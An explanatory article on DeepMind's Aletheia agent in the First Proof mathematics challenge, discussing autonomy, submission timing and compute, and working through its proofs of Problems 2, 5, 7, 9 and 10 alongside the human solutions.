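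Abstaining also has a drawback, because a mathematician learns almost nothing from "No solution found". In the organisers' own trials on Problem 6, about finding large, weakly connected sets in graphs, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro reported that it could not answer the question but proved that the constant in the problem can be at most 1/2. Gemini presented its answer as a full proof, but the final part was very vague, and Daniel Spielman, who set the problem, doubted that anyone could repair it. When Aletheia abstains, the reader doesn't have to deal with a dubious proof like Gemini's, but also doesn't get a partial result like ChatGPT's.

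### What "autonomous" means here

The organisers asked for proofs that a system produces "in an autonomous way", without human mathematical ideas. Feng and colleagues found this ambiguous and discuss two borderline cases.

In one case, a human reviewer asks the AI to clarify a technical point, as often happens in ordinary peer review, and the AI makes the argument more rigorous. They think the result could still count as autonomous if the full transcript is public and observers agree that the reviewer supplied no mathematics. But on problems this hard, only an expert could see which point needs clarifying, so the process would still involve an expert. The team avoided this problem by not asking the model anything after it answered.

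The other case is a human expert who picks the best of many attempts. The Aletheia team reads the organisers' rules as not forbidding this, but objects to it because it can bring a "potentially huge performance advantage" that has little to do with what the AI can do. The team did the same on a much smaller scale when it chose its preferred answers from two attempts, and it concedes that this choice "admittedly draws upon our own expertise".

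Feng and colleagues have better support for their claim that no human intervened in generating the proofs. If they describe the procedure accurately, people decided which agents to run and when to start and stop them, but those decisions contributed no mathematics. Outsiders can read the published prompts and outputs, but they cannot check whether the team made other attempts.

The team's report also includes an answer to Problem 10 that Feng and colleagues leave out of Aletheia's score, saying it did not meet their standard of strict autonomy. Two of the report's authors, Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff, generated several answers with the public version of Deep Think, then had the model compare and combine the two strongest.

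#### The complaint about a one-shot rule

*DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof* is a blogger's post of a conversation with Gemini, Google's chatbot. In it, Gemini writes that the DeepMind team "explicitly broke" a one-shot rule. It objects to the use of more than one agent and to the filter prompt, which it describes as self-correction disguised as formatting.

In February, no rule limited each system to one shot per question with no further interaction. That rule appears in First Proof's *Second Batch Announcement* (2026), which sets out the organisers' plan, dated 14 March, for the second batch, a month after Aletheia's run. The blogger had given Gemini this plan, and Gemini applied it to the first batch. The organisers had used one-shot prompts in their own trials of the first batch, but Abouzaid and Srivastava confirm that they enforced no rules on participants.

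Even the later "one shot" rule, used for the second batch, would have allowed the filter. The rule meant that nobody could interact with a system once it had the problems. A system could be an agent rather than a single model, and the organisers set no limit on the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). DeepMind had fixed its filter prompt in advance, so it could have built the filtering step into the agent.

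The complaint about choosing between agents is stronger. Second-batch entrants had to return one solution per problem, with no human selection. Under those rules, the team would have needed to automate the choice between Aletheia's two agents or enter only one. Aletheia would also have had to finish within 24 hours, whereas the agents had more than a week in February.

The blogger and Gemini also object that the text of Problem 10 gives away the method. It does name one, since participants had to explain how a preconditioned conjugate gradient solver, a standard iterative technique, can solve the system efficiently. But Tamara Kolda, who set the problem, wrote that wording, and every participant received it. Naming the method makes Problem 10 a narrower test than the others, but it doesn't make Aletheia's answer less autonomous.

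### The evidence on timing

DeepMind's team did not yet have internal permission to publish, so they e-mailed their solutions privately to the organisers at 11:07 pm Pacific time on 13 February, 52 minutes before the organisers released their own proofs. They attached a draft of their report with a table showing how they rated each answer and which one they preferred.

They posted the solutions publicly at 9:27 am on 18 February on Zulip, the chat forum where participants discussed the problems. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, confirmed in the same thread that the solutions had existed before the deadline.

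The timing is the best-supported part of DeepMind's account, because someone outside the company has vouched for it. It means that neither the agents nor the people choosing between their answers could have used the organisers' released proofs. The team later revised its judgement of how good several answers were, but it had already committed to a preferred answer for each problem.

In the e-mail, the team mistakenly labelled Agent B's answer to Problem 10 as Agent A's and left out Agent A's answer. The e-mail therefore does not record the text of one of Agent A's four correct answers. This does not affect the best-of-two score, because the preferred answer to Problem 10 was Agent B's.

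A larger gap is that answers could have come from sources other than the organisers' proofs. Aletheia can search the web, and other participants were working on the same problems that week. Armstrong and colleagues saw one of their models find a very recent write-up that claimed to prove a theorem "suspiciously close" to what the model needed. They suspected it came from another First Proof participant, and from then on told their models not to use references from 2026.

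Nothing suggests that Aletheia found anything of this kind. The newest source cited in any of the six preferred answers dates from 2021. But an agent can use a source without citing it, so the references alone cannot rule this out. A log of the pages the agents opened would be better evidence.

### Inference cost

Feng and colleagues report Aletheia's inference computation only relative to the amount it used to prove Erdős-1051, a question about whether a certain sum can be a fraction. Every candidate solution in the First Proof run used more than that proof did. They suggest treating the amount of computation as a rough measure of how difficult a problem was for the agent, but caution that the Erdős run used a different base model.

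Problem 7 took about ten times as much computation as anything the team had seen before. The Generator needed far more computation to draft a proof, and drafts went back and forth between it and the Verifier more often before the Verifier approved one. This fits the problem's history, since Weinberger's 2023 book had presented it as open. The extra computation did not guarantee a correct proof, since Agent A failed on the same problem. Agent B's proof arrived too late for the team to check it properly before the deadline.

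The comparison covers only the problems for which the agents returned a candidate solution, so it leaves out the compute Aletheia used on the others. That could be a large share of the total, because an agent that abstains on reaching its preset limit has used all the compute it was allowed.

Feng and colleagues give no absolute figures for the money, tokens or hours of computing the run used, so a mathematics department could not work out from their paper whether it could afford a similar run. The only hint is that DeepMind stopped the third variant to save computation. For the second batch, the organisers required every system to log its tokens, and they published the costs.

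Some of the problems may not need an agent like Aletheia. Mokhtari and Woodruff guided the public version of Deep Think to a solution to Problem 10, using much less computation than Aletheia did. Their solution has the same theoretical running time as Agent A's and, when the data contain many observations, a shorter one than Agent B's, which the team had submitted as its preferred answer.

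## The proofs for Problems 2, 5, 9 and 10

Every expert who judged Aletheia's preferred answers to Problems 2, 5, 9 and 10 accepted them. For comparison, *First Proof Solutions and Comments* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) includes a human solution to each problem, written by the person who set it, often with co-authors.

Aletheia and the humans began all four solutions in much the same way. They chose the same function in Problem 2, reached the same criterion in Problem 5 and wrote down the same polynomials in Problem 9, and the statement of Problem 10 specified the kind of algorithm to use. Their solutions differ later, and some of the differences are in Aletheia's favour.

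### Problem 2: one function for every representation

For a prime $p$, a number in the field of $p$-adic numbers is small if it is divisible by a high power of $p$. Problem 2 is about invertible matrices with entries in a field of this kind. A representation of a matrix group is a way for the group to act on a vector space, and in this problem each vector corresponds to a function on the group.

A Rankin–Selberg integral combines a function $W$ from a representation $\Pi$ of the $(n+1)\times(n+1)$ matrices with a function $V$ from a representation $\pi$ of the $n\times n$ matrices. It also depends on a complex number $s$. Number theorists use these integrals to study L-functions, which are related to the Riemann zeta function. An integral that is zero is no use for this, so they look for a $W$ and a $V$ that make it nonzero.

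The conductor $p^c$ measures how complicated $\pi$ is. Let $K_n$ be the group of $n\times n$ matrices that have $p$-adic integer entries and whose inverses do too. Let $K_1(p^c)$ be the subgroup of matrices in $K_n$ whose last row is $(0,\dots,0,1)$ modulo $p^c$. Then $c$ is the smallest exponent for which $\pi$ contains a non-zero function that $K_1(p^c)$ leaves unchanged.

Paul Nelson, who set the problem, asks whether a single $W$ works for every $\pi$. This means that for each $\pi$, after shifting $W$ by a matrix that depends only on the conductor of $\pi$, some $V$ must make the integral finite and non-zero at every $s$.

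#### Removing the variable $s$

The variable $s$ enters the integral only through the factor $|\det g|^{s-1/2}$. Agent A chooses a $W$ that is zero on the $n\times n$ matrices except on $K_n$ and its multiples by certain triangular matrices. All of these have a determinant of $p$-adic size 1, so the factor equals 1 whatever $s$ is. The shift multiplies $W$ by a phase, a complex number of size 1 that depends only on the bottom-right entry $k_{nn}$ of the matrix. This leaves

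$$\int_{K_n} \psi(-Q k_{nn})\, V(k)\, dk,$$

where $Q$ can be $p^{-c}$ and $\psi$ is a standard function that turns $p$-adic numbers into phases. The integral is finite because $K_n$ is compact, and the choice of $W$ does not involve $\pi$. The harder task is to show that for every $\pi$ some $V$ makes this integral non-zero.

#### The case $n = 1$

When $n=1$ the matrices are single numbers, and $\pi$ is a character $\chi$, a function with $\chi(ab)=\chi(a)\chi(b)$. The only choices for $V$ are multiples of $\chi$. For $c\ge 1$, the integral becomes an average over the remainders $a$ modulo $p^c$ that $p$ does not divide:

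$$\frac{1}{p^c-p^{c-1}}\sum_{a}\chi(a)\,e^{-2\pi i a/p^c}.$$

The sum is a Gauss sum. For example, take $p=5$ and $c=1$, and let $\chi$ equal $1$ at 1 and 4, and $-1$ at 2 and 3. The sum is then $2\cos 72^\circ - 2\cos 144^\circ = \sqrt5$, and the integral is $\sqrt5/4$, or about 0.56.

Aletheia's argument shows without any calculation that the sum cannot be zero. Replacing $a$ by $ya$ in the exponent, for $y$ from 1 to 4, only multiplies the sum by a number of absolute value 1. So if the sum were zero for one $y$, it would be zero for all four. These sums are Fourier coefficients of $\chi$, treated as a function on the remainders 0 to 4 with $\chi(0)=0$. If all four were zero, only the constant term would remain and $\chi$ would be constant, which is impossible because $\chi(0)=0$ and $\chi(1)=1$.

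If the conductor is 25, the same reasoning leaves only the Fourier coefficients at multiples of 5. The character would then repeat every five steps, so it would be a character modulo 5, which contradicts its conductor being 25.

#### The general case

For larger $n$, the last row of the matrix takes the place of the number $a$. Agent A starts from the newform $V_0$, the function in $\pi$ that $K_1(p^c)$ leaves unchanged, scaled so that its value at the identity matrix is 1. If $c=0$, the phase is always 1 and the integral is the volume of $K_n$.

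If $c\ge1$, Agent A assumes that the integral vanishes for $V_0$ and for all its translates by matrices in $K_n$. It groups the matrices in $K_n$ by their last row modulo $p^c$ and writes $H(\eta)$ for the integral of $V_0$ over the matrices with last row $\eta$. The assumption implies that the Fourier transform of $H$ is zero at every vector with an entry not divisible by $p$, so adding a multiple of $p^{c-1}$ to $\eta$ does not change $H(\eta)$.

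At $\eta=(0,\dots,0,1)$, $H$ equals the volume of $K_1(p^c)$, which is positive. There are $p^n$ shifts of this row by multiples of $p^{c-1}$, so summing $H$ over them gives $p^n$ times that volume. The sum is also the integral of $V_0$ over the larger group $K_1(p^{c-1})$. This integral is zero, because averaging $V_0$ over the larger group gives a function in $\pi$ that is invariant under that group, and by the definition of the conductor the only such function is zero. The sum cannot be both positive and zero, so at least one translate of $V_0$ must give a non-zero integral.

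Feng and colleagues call the solution "flawless" apart from its two incomplete citations.

#### Nelson's proof

Nelson's solution begins with the same $W$. He then applies the Godement–Jacquet functional equation, which relates an integral over matrices to another involving a Fourier transform. The equation turns the shifted integral into an integral of the newform over $K_1(p^c)$, where the newform equals 1.

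Nelson names a specific $V$ and calculates the integral exactly. Its size is roughly $p^{-cn/2}$. In the example with $p=5$, his formula gives a size of $\sqrt5/4$, which matches the direct calculation. Agent A proves only that some translate works, without identifying it or estimating the integral. This answers the question asked and uses more elementary tools, but a number theorist who needs numerical bounds on L-functions would prefer Nelson's proof.

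Finding $W$ was the easier half of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues report that in their own trials ChatGPT 5.2 Pro reached the same integral, then tried to find a $V$ that makes the integrand constant. This fails because the terms of the Gauss sum point in different directions in the complex plane, so one has to prove that they do not cancel.

### Problem 5: connectivity when only some symmetries count

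A spectrum is a stabilised version of a topological space. Its homotopy groups describe the different ways of mapping spheres into it, and the spectrum is $k$-connective if these groups vanish below dimension $k$. When a finite group $G$ acts on a spectrum $X$, each subgroup $J$ has geometric fixed points $\Phi^J X$, which are roughly the part of $X$ that $J$ leaves in place. In Problem 5, Andrew Blumberg asks for a criterion that uses the connectivity of these parts to decide where $X$ belongs in a "slice filtration".

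The filtration sorts spectra by the spheres needed to build them. If a subgroup $H$ permutes the points of a finite set $T$, it also permutes the coordinates of a vector space with one coordinate for each point. Adding a point at infinity turns this space into a sphere of dimension $|T|$, on which $H$ also acts. The points fixed by a subgroup $J$ of $H$ form a sphere whose dimension is the number of $J$-orbits in $T$, because a vector is fixed exactly when its coordinates are equal along each orbit.

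A transfer system $\mathcal O$ is a list of pairs of subgroups, written $K\to H$, that satisfies a few consistency rules. A set $T$ is allowed if each of its orbits is isomorphic to $H/K$ for some pair on the list. Agent A defines level $n$ of the filtration as everything one can build from allowed spheres of dimension at least $n$.

#### The criterion

For a subgroup $J$, let $J_{\mathcal O}$ be the smallest subgroup $K$ with $K\to J$. Agent A defines the index of $J$ relative to the transfer system as

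$$\|J\|_{\mathcal O}=\frac{|J|}{|J_{\mathcal O}|},$$

which is the size of the largest allowed orbit of $J$. Its theorem says that a connective $X$ (one with no homotopy in negative dimensions) is in level $n$ exactly when, for every subgroup $J$, the fixed part $\Phi^J X$ is $\lceil n/\|J\|_{\mathcal O}\rceil$-connective. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

One direction follows from counting orbits. If a set has at least $n$ points and no orbit has more than $\|J\|_{\mathcal O}$ points, then the set has at least $n/\|J\|_{\mathcal O}$ orbits. The part of an allowed sphere that $J$ fixes therefore has dimension at least $n/\|J\|_{\mathcal O}$. Gluing spheres together preserves this bound, so everything in level $n$ satisfies it.

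For the converse, Agent A uses induction on the size of the group. It splits $X$ into a piece that comes from the smaller subgroups and a piece that depends only on $\Phi^G X$. Induction handles the first piece. The second is made from spheres of dimension $k\ge n/\|G\|_{\mathcal O}$, and Agent A shows that each of them is in level $n$ by taking $k$ copies of the largest allowed orbit of $G$. The corresponding sphere has dimension $k\|G\|_{\mathcal O}\ge n$, so it is in level $n$, and the part that $G$ fixes has dimension $k$.

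#### The group of order two

A group of order two has only two subgroups, the trivial one and the whole group. The full transfer system includes the pair (trivial group → whole group), and the trivial system does not. For $n=3$ the theorem gives these conditions:

| Transfer system | Index of the trivial subgroup | Index of the whole group | $X$ is in level 3 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 2 | $X$ is 3-connective and its fixed part is 2-connective |
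| Trivial | 1 | 1 | $X$ and its fixed part are both 3-connective |

Let $T$ consist of two points that the group swaps and one that it fixes. The sphere has dimension 3, and the fixed sphere inside it has dimension 2. The larger sphere is in level 3 for the full system but only level 2 for the trivial system, which does not allow the swapped pair.

For any finite group, the full system gives a theorem that Michael Hill and Carolyn Yarnall published in 2018. Other systems can give less regular conditions. In the cyclic group of order four, suppose the only pair of different subgroups on the list is (trivial group → group of order two). Level 4 then requires connectivity 4 for $X$ itself, 2 for the part fixed by the subgroup of order two, and 4 for the part fixed by the whole group.

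#### The ambiguity and Agent B's reading

In Problem 5, the solver must define the slice filtration before proving anything about it, and topologists have used more than one definition. Experts told Feng and colleagues that the wording was ambiguous. Agent A's solution explicitly adapted the "regular" slice filtration, the version the reviewers expected. Agent B's solution used an older definition that differs from modern usage, and the reviewers classed it as a misinterpretation and did not check its mathematics.

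Feng and colleagues don't say which definition Agent B used. It was probably the original one, which Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel used in their work on the Kervaire invariant problem. It also includes certain spheres with one dimension removed as building blocks. For the group of order two, one of these is a circle that the group reflects. The reflection fixes two points, a sphere of dimension 0. This circle is in level 1 under the original definition but level 0 under the regular one, so the two definitions need different criteria.

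#### The human proof

In Blumberg's solution, an excerpt from a paper with Hill and Tyler Lawson, the criterion is that the index of each subgroup times the connectivity of its fixed part must be at least $n$. This is equivalent to Agent A's condition because connectivity is a whole number. Agent A's proof follows Hill and Yarnall's paper as closely as Blumberg's does, including the split into two pieces.

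The human authors develop more of the theory. They construct the whole tower of approximations for the filtration, and they find the exact level for a basic class of spectra that depend only on $\Phi^G X$, while Agent A needs only a lower bound. But they twice say that an earlier published proof carries over with essentially no change. Agent A writes out more of these steps, which makes its argument easier to check without the older papers. Its answer is still the least original of the four, because the main idea is to replace the order of a subgroup in a known theorem with its index.

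### Problem 9: detecting factors that split

In computer vision, a $3\times4$ matrix describes how a camera maps points in space to points in a picture. Problem 9 starts with $n\ge5$ such matrices, chosen generically, meaning they have no special relationship to one another. For any four of them, with repeats allowed, taking one row from each gives a $4\times4$ matrix. There are 81 ways to choose the rows, and the 81 determinants form a $3\times3\times3\times3$ tensor, an array with four indices.

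Each small tensor is now multiplied by its own factor $\lambda_{\alpha\beta\gamma\delta}$, where the indices identify the four matrices it came from. Joe Kileel, who set the problem, asks for polynomial equations in the scaled tensors that hold exactly when the factors split into a product, $\lambda_{\alpha\beta\gamma\delta}=u_\alpha v_\beta w_\gamma x_\delta$. The equations must not depend on the matrices, and their degree must not grow with $n$. The case of four identical indices does not matter, because any four rows chosen from a three-row matrix include a repeat, which makes the determinant zero.

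The proof in Feng and colleagues' report comes from the abandoned third variant of Aletheia. The proof combines all the small tensors into one large array with sides of length $3n$. One can flatten this array into a matrix in four ways, using one index for the rows and the other three for the columns. The polynomials are the $5\times5$ minors of these four matrices, meaning the determinants formed from any five rows and five columns. Each has degree 5, whatever $n$ is.

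For $n=5$, the large array has 50,625 entries, and each of its four flattenings is a $15\times3{,}375$ matrix. Together, the flattenings have about $4\times10^{19}$ minors of size $5\times5$. These all vanish exactly when every flattening has rank at most 4, so a computer can check the ranks directly instead of calculating each minor.

#### Why the minors vanish

If the factors split, one can multiply each row of the original matrices by its own factor. Every entry of the large array is then an ordinary determinant of four scaled rows. Expanding the determinant along its top row gives four terms, each an entry of that row times a number that depends only on the other three rows, and so only on the column of the flattening. For $n=5$, the flattening is therefore the product of a $15\times4$ matrix and a $4\times3{,}375$ matrix. Its rank is at most 4, so all its $5\times5$ minors are zero.

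A single wrong factor changes the rank. For example, if $\lambda_{1234}$ is 2 and every other factor is 1, the twelve rows of the first flattening that come from matrices 2 to 5 still span a four-dimensional space. But the three rows from matrix 1 now add three dimensions. The rank rises from 4 to 7, so some of the minors are no longer zero.

#### Recovering the factors

For the converse, which is harder, suppose that the first flattening has rank at most 4. Its rows come in groups of three, one group for each original matrix, and each group spans a three-dimensional space. These spaces all lie in a space of at most four dimensions, so any two of them share at least two dimensions. For matrices $\alpha$ and $\mu$, some combinations of $\alpha$'s rows in the flattening therefore equal combinations of $\mu$'s rows.

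Let $x$ and $y$ be the matching combinations of rows in the original matrices. In the columns that belong to a triple $B=(\beta,\gamma,\delta)$, the equality becomes

$$\lambda_{\alpha B}\,\Psi_B(x)=\lambda_{\mu B}\,\Psi_B(y),$$

where $\Psi_B(x)$ is the list of determinants that have $x$ as their top row. If the three matrices in $B$ are not all the same, different vectors always give different lists. So $y$ must be a multiple of $x$, and the multiple is $\lambda_{\alpha B}/\lambda_{\mu B}$. But $x$ and $y$ were the same vectors for every $B$, so this ratio cannot depend on $B$. Aletheia treats triples of three identical indices separately, because $\Psi_B$ sends some non-zero vectors to zero there.

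Because the ratio is constant, $\lambda_{\alpha B}=u_\alpha Y_B$, where $Y_B$ depends only on the other three indices. The other flattenings give $v$, $w$ and $x$ in the same way. To combine these four results, Aletheia divides $\lambda_{\alpha\beta\gamma\delta}$ by $u_\alpha v_\beta w_\gamma x_\delta$, and changing any one index leaves the quotient the same. It then shows that any allowed set of indices can be changed to $(1,2,3,4)$ one index at a time, without ever making all four equal.

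The order of the changes matters. Starting from $(2,1,1,1)$, changing the first index to 1 would give the forbidden $(1,1,1,1)$, but changing the second index to 3 beforehand avoids this. Since a path that avoids forbidden tuples always exists, the quotient is one constant, which Aletheia absorbs into $u$.

#### Kileel's proof

Kileel uses the same polynomials but proves the converse differently. He first rescales the factors so that those with three indices equal to 1 become 1. He then chooses particular $5\times5$ minors and solves for the remaining factors, which equal $c$, $c^2$ or $c^3$ for some number $c$, depending on whether two, one or none of their indices equal 1. Each of his three steps needs a certain polynomial to be nonzero somewhere, which he confirms by evaluating it on random matrices with a computer.

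A patient reader can check Aletheia's proof of the converse without a computer, using only linear algebra. Kileel's proof has the advantage of showing that a small selection of the minors is enough. Kileel's earlier three-index theorem may have helped Aletheia choose the polynomials, but Aletheia's answer cites no sources.

The answer's reasoning is sound. Its main weakness is its prose, which takes longer to read than it should. One condition supposedly "strictly mandates non-monochromatic parity", but this only means that the four indices are not all equal, which has nothing to do with parity. Words like "universally" and "securely" add nothing to the routine steps where they appear.

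### Problem 10: a large system with missing data

Many data sets are tables with more than two indices, such as patient, gene and time. A CP decomposition approximates such a table, called a tensor, by a sum of $r$ terms, each a product of one vector per index. A common method solves for the vectors of one index at a time, holding the others fixed. In Problem 10, Tamara Kolda asks about one such step when some of the data are missing and the vectors being solved for should vary smoothly along their index, such as time.

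Let $n$ be the number of values this index takes. An $n\times n$ matrix $K$, the kernel, encodes the smoothness, and the vectors to be found are the columns of $KW$ for an unknown $n\times r$ matrix $W$. Finding $W$ means solving the linear system with matrix

$$M^TM+\lambda\,(I_r\otimes K),\quad\text{where } M=S^T(Z\otimes K).$$

Here $Z$ contains products of the fixed vectors, $S$ selects the $q$ observed entries of the tensor, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method favours smooth solutions. The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other.

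The unknown has only $nr$ entries, or 1,000 for $n=100$ and $r=10$, but $Z\otimes K$ has $N$ rows, where $N$ counts all the entries of the tensor, observed or not. For a tensor measuring 100 by 1,000 by 1,000, $N$ is 100 million and $Z\otimes K$ would have 100 billion entries. Even with only the observed entries, forming the system matrix takes about $qn^2r^2$ operations. For $q=10{,}000$ that is 10 billion, ten times as many as it then takes to solve the system directly.

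#### Agent B's method

The conjugate gradient method, which the question prescribes, starts from a guess and improves it in rounds. In each round it needs only the product of the system matrix with a vector, so nobody has to form the matrix. Agent B arranges the vector as an $n\times r$ matrix $V$ and computes the product as follows:

1. Multiply $V$ by the kernel to get $U=KV$. This takes $n^2r$ operations.
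2. For each observed entry, multiply the matching row of $U$ by the matching row of $Z$ and add up the results. This takes $qr$ operations for all $q$ entries.
3. Multiply each of those $q$ numbers by its row of $Z$, and add up the results for each value of the smooth index. This takes another $qr$ operations.
4. Multiply the result by $K$ and add $\lambda U$. The multiplication takes $n^2r$ operations.

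No step goes through all $N$ entries. Agent B also never stores $Z$, since it can calculate a row from the fixed vectors whenever an observed entry requires it.

Kolda's solution, written with Johannes Brust, takes more computation per round than Agent B's. It gives each observation its own copy of a kernel row, so multiplying by the kernel takes $qnr$ operations. The kernel has only $n$ different rows, so Agent B multiplies by each of them once and looks up the result for each observation. At these sizes, this cuts the computation per round by a factor of about 50.

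#### Agent A's precomputation

Agent A goes further and takes the observations out of the rounds altogether. Feng and colleagues explain the method through the answer from the public version of Gemini Deep Think, which used the same one. Let $z_m$ be the row of $Z$ for observation $m$, written as a column. For each value $i$ of the smooth index, the method adds up the $r\times r$ matrices

$$E^{(i)}=\sum_m z_m z_m^T$$

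over all observations with that value. In Agent B's method, steps 2 and 3 together turn row $i$ of $U$ into $\sum_m (U_i z_m)z_m^T$. This equals $U_iE^{(i)}$, so a single multiplication by a small matrix replaces the pass through the data.

At the sizes above, each value of the index has 100 observations on average. Processing them in steps 2 and 3 takes about 2,000 multiplications, while multiplying by a $10\times10$ matrix takes 100.

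#### Operation counts

The table compares the methods for $n=100$, $r=10$ and $q=10{,}000$. It omits constant factors and the computation common to all the methods. The last column assumes 50 rounds for each iterative method.

| Method | Preparation | Each round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct solution | 10 billion to form the matrix, 1 billion to solve | none | 11 billion |
| Kolda and Brust | about 100 million | 10 million | about 600 million |
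| Agent B | 200,000 | 200,000 | about 10 million |
| Agent A | about 2.1 million | 110,000 | about 7.6 million |

At this size, Agent A's advantage over Agent B is modest, and Agent A needs about 21 rounds to make up for its longer preparation. The gap grows with the amount of data. With a million observations, Agent B would need about 10 million operations per round, while Agent A would still need only 110,000.

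In practice the number of rounds would differ, because each method uses a different preconditioner, a simple approximation to the system matrix that speeds up the search. Agent B uses only the matrix's diagonal entries. Agent A uses $n$ blocks of size $r\times r$, which also capture how the $r$ terms of the decomposition interact, so it will probably need fewer rounds. Kolda and Brust use the diagonal too, but only after rewriting the system in terms of the kernel's eigenvectors. Neither they nor Agent B proves a limit on the number of rounds, though Kolda and Brust expect it not to be too large.

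The human solution also adds a small extra term to the system to guarantee a unique solution. Agent B leaves the system as Kolda stated it, so there can be many solutions $W$ when $K$ has no inverse. They all give the same $KW$ as long as $\lambda$ is positive, so this doesn't affect the decomposition.

Agent B's solution describes its method as "optimal", but this is false for large data sets, where Agent A's method is faster. Feng and colleagues describe the amount of computation Agent A's method needs per round as optimal, but they give no argument that a method needing less is impossible. Agent B's solution cites no literature, and neither does the AI answer whose main idea Kolda traced to an earlier paper.

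## The proofs for Problems 7 and 8

Aletheia's score on Problems 7 and 8 depends on Agent B's proofs. The proof for Problem 7 is sound, with small faults in its citations. The proof for Problem 8 has a workable plan but skips details in two places.

### Problem 7: lattices with an element of order 2

The symmetries of a tiling are the motions that carry the pattern onto itself. A uniform lattice is a group of such motions, where the tiled space can be curved, like hyperbolic space, and its motions form a semisimple Lie group. "Uniform" means the tiles are bounded. The lattice has 2-torsion if it contains an element of order 2, such as a half-turn about a point, which gives the identity when done twice.

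Some lattices are also fundamental groups. The fundamental group of a space describes its loops, and it acts on the universal cover, which is the space unrolled. A torus, for example, unrolls into a flat plane, and its fundamental group acts on the plane by translations. Every element of a fundamental group except the identity moves every point of the universal cover.

A half-turn fixes a point of hyperbolic space. So if a lattice $\Gamma$ contains one, the quotient of hyperbolic space by $\Gamma$ is not a manifold with fundamental group $\Gamma$. Shmuel Weinberger asks whether some other closed manifold could have this fundamental group if its universal cover only needs to have the rational homology of a point.

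Homology counts holes, but rational homology leaves out a hole if going round it several times is equivalent to not going round it at all. For example, gluing together opposite points of a sphere gives the projective plane, which has a loop that cannot shrink to a point. Going round that loop twice gives a loop that can shrink to a point, so the projective plane has the same rational homology as a point. A space with this property is called rationally acyclic.

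The question would be easy if the universal cover had the mod 2 homology of a point. By a theorem of Paul Smith, a map of order 2 on a finite-dimensional space with that homology must have a fixed point, whereas nontrivial elements of a fundamental group act on the universal cover without fixed points. But a rationally acyclic space may not have the mod 2 homology of a point, and then Smith's theorem does not apply.

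Fowler's theorem covers odd primes, and Weinberger later settled the open order-2 case with Sylvain Cappell and Min Yan. Feng and colleagues note that this proof first appeared in print with the First Proof solutions.

Abouzaid and colleagues point out that, for some of these lattices, Fowler's work gives a finite complex (a space made of finitely many cells) with the right fundamental group and a rationally acyclic universal cover. This complex also satisfies the rational form of Poincaré duality, a symmetry between the holes of a manifold in complementary dimensions. A proof that used only these properties would rule out a space that exists, so a correct proof has to use something more about manifolds. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026), another attempt at the ten problems, claims to turn a finite complex of this kind into a manifold and so wrongly answers yes.

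#### Agent B's proof

Agent B argues by contradiction. Suppose that a closed manifold $M$ has fundamental group $\Gamma$ and a rationally acyclic universal cover $\tilde M$. Let $X$ be the curved space on which $\Gamma$ acts as a lattice. By Selberg's lemma, $\Gamma$ has a normal subgroup $\Gamma_0$ of finite index in which only the identity has finite order. The quotients $M_0=\tilde M/\Gamma_0$ and $X_0=X/\Gamma_0$ are then closed manifolds.

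An element of order 2 in $\Gamma$ acts on each of these manifolds as an involution, a map that undoes itself. It has fixed points on $X_0$, as a half-turn does, but none on $M_0$, because $\Gamma$ acts on $\tilde M$ without fixed points.

Agent B then constructs a map $f$ from $M_0$ to $X_0$ that respects the involutions. Its degree $D$ is the number of times $f$ wraps $M_0$ around $X_0$, counted with signs. Since both universal covers are rationally acyclic, $f$ matches the rational homology of the two manifolds, so they have the same dimension and $D$ is not zero. Agent B reaches a contradiction by proving that $D$ is both even and equal to $1$ or $-1$.

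Counting points shows that $D$ is even. Let $p$ be a point of $X_0$ that the involution fixes. If $f$ sends a point $x$ to $p$, it also sends the partner of $x$ to $p$, because $f$ respects the involutions. No point of $M_0$ is its own partner, so the points that $f$ sends to $p$ come in pairs. After a small adjustment to $f$, there are finitely many of these points and their number has the same parity as $D$, so $D$ is even.

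Agent B reaches the same conclusion by a more technical argument. It uses mod 2 equivariant cohomology, which takes account of the involution as well as the space. If $D$ were odd, the equivariant cohomology of $X_0$ would embed in that of $M_0$. By a localisation theorem, an algebraic operation leaves only the part that comes from fixed points. This part is non-zero for $X_0$ and zero for $M_0$, so no such embedding exists. Agent B also keeps all its spaces orientable, which is unnecessary because orientation makes no difference mod 2.

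The half of the proof showing that $D$ is $1$ or $-1$ uses the symmetric signature, an invariant that treats Poincaré duality on a manifold as a kind of quadratic form. Under the map $f$, the form for $M_0$ corresponds to $D$ times the form for $X_0$. Over the real numbers, the size of $D$ makes no difference because it can be removed by rescaling. For example, substituting $x=y/\sqrt6$ turns $6x^2$ into $y^2$ and $-6x^2$ into $-y^2$. The two signatures therefore agree up to the sign of $D$.

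The next step is to get from signatures back to the manifolds. The strong Novikov conjecture implies that the signature determines a certain rational homology class, and Gennadi Kasparov proved the conjecture in 1988 for discrete subgroups of connected Lie groups. It gives

$$f_*\bigl(L(M_0)\cap[M_0]\bigr)=\operatorname{sgn}(D)\,\bigl(L(X_0)\cap[X_0]\bigr).$$

Here $[M_0]$ and $[X_0]$ are the fundamental classes, which represent the whole manifolds in homology. $L$ is the Hirzebruch class, a sum of terms that starts with 1. Only this 1 contributes in the top dimension, where the equation becomes $f_*[M_0]=\operatorname{sgn}(D)[X_0]$. Since $f_*[M_0]=D[X_0]$ by the definition of degree, $D$ equals its own sign, which is impossible for a nonzero even number.

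This argument avoids the trap because it uses properties of manifolds that do not follow from rational duality. The parity step needs duality mod 2, and the signature step needs a Hirzebruch class whose degree-zero term is 1.

The faults are minor. Agent B credits the localisation theorem to Atiyah and Borel, but Feng and colleagues trace the version it uses to a 1988 paper by Dwyer and Wilkerson. Selberg's lemma applies only to groups of matrices, and Agent B assumes without proof that $\Gamma$ is one. Some semisimple Lie groups are not matrix groups, but specialists in this area conventionally assume that they are. The automated checker in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* stalled on this assumption.

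#### Agent A's error

Agent A gave two arguments for the right answer, and both depend on the same false claim about Euler characteristics. The Euler characteristic of a finite complex is the number of vertices minus edges plus faces, with the signs continuing to alternate in higher dimensions. For an octahedron, it is $6-12+8=2$. Identifying opposite points pairs up the cells, so the quotient has half as many of each, and its Euler characteristic is $3-6+4=1$.

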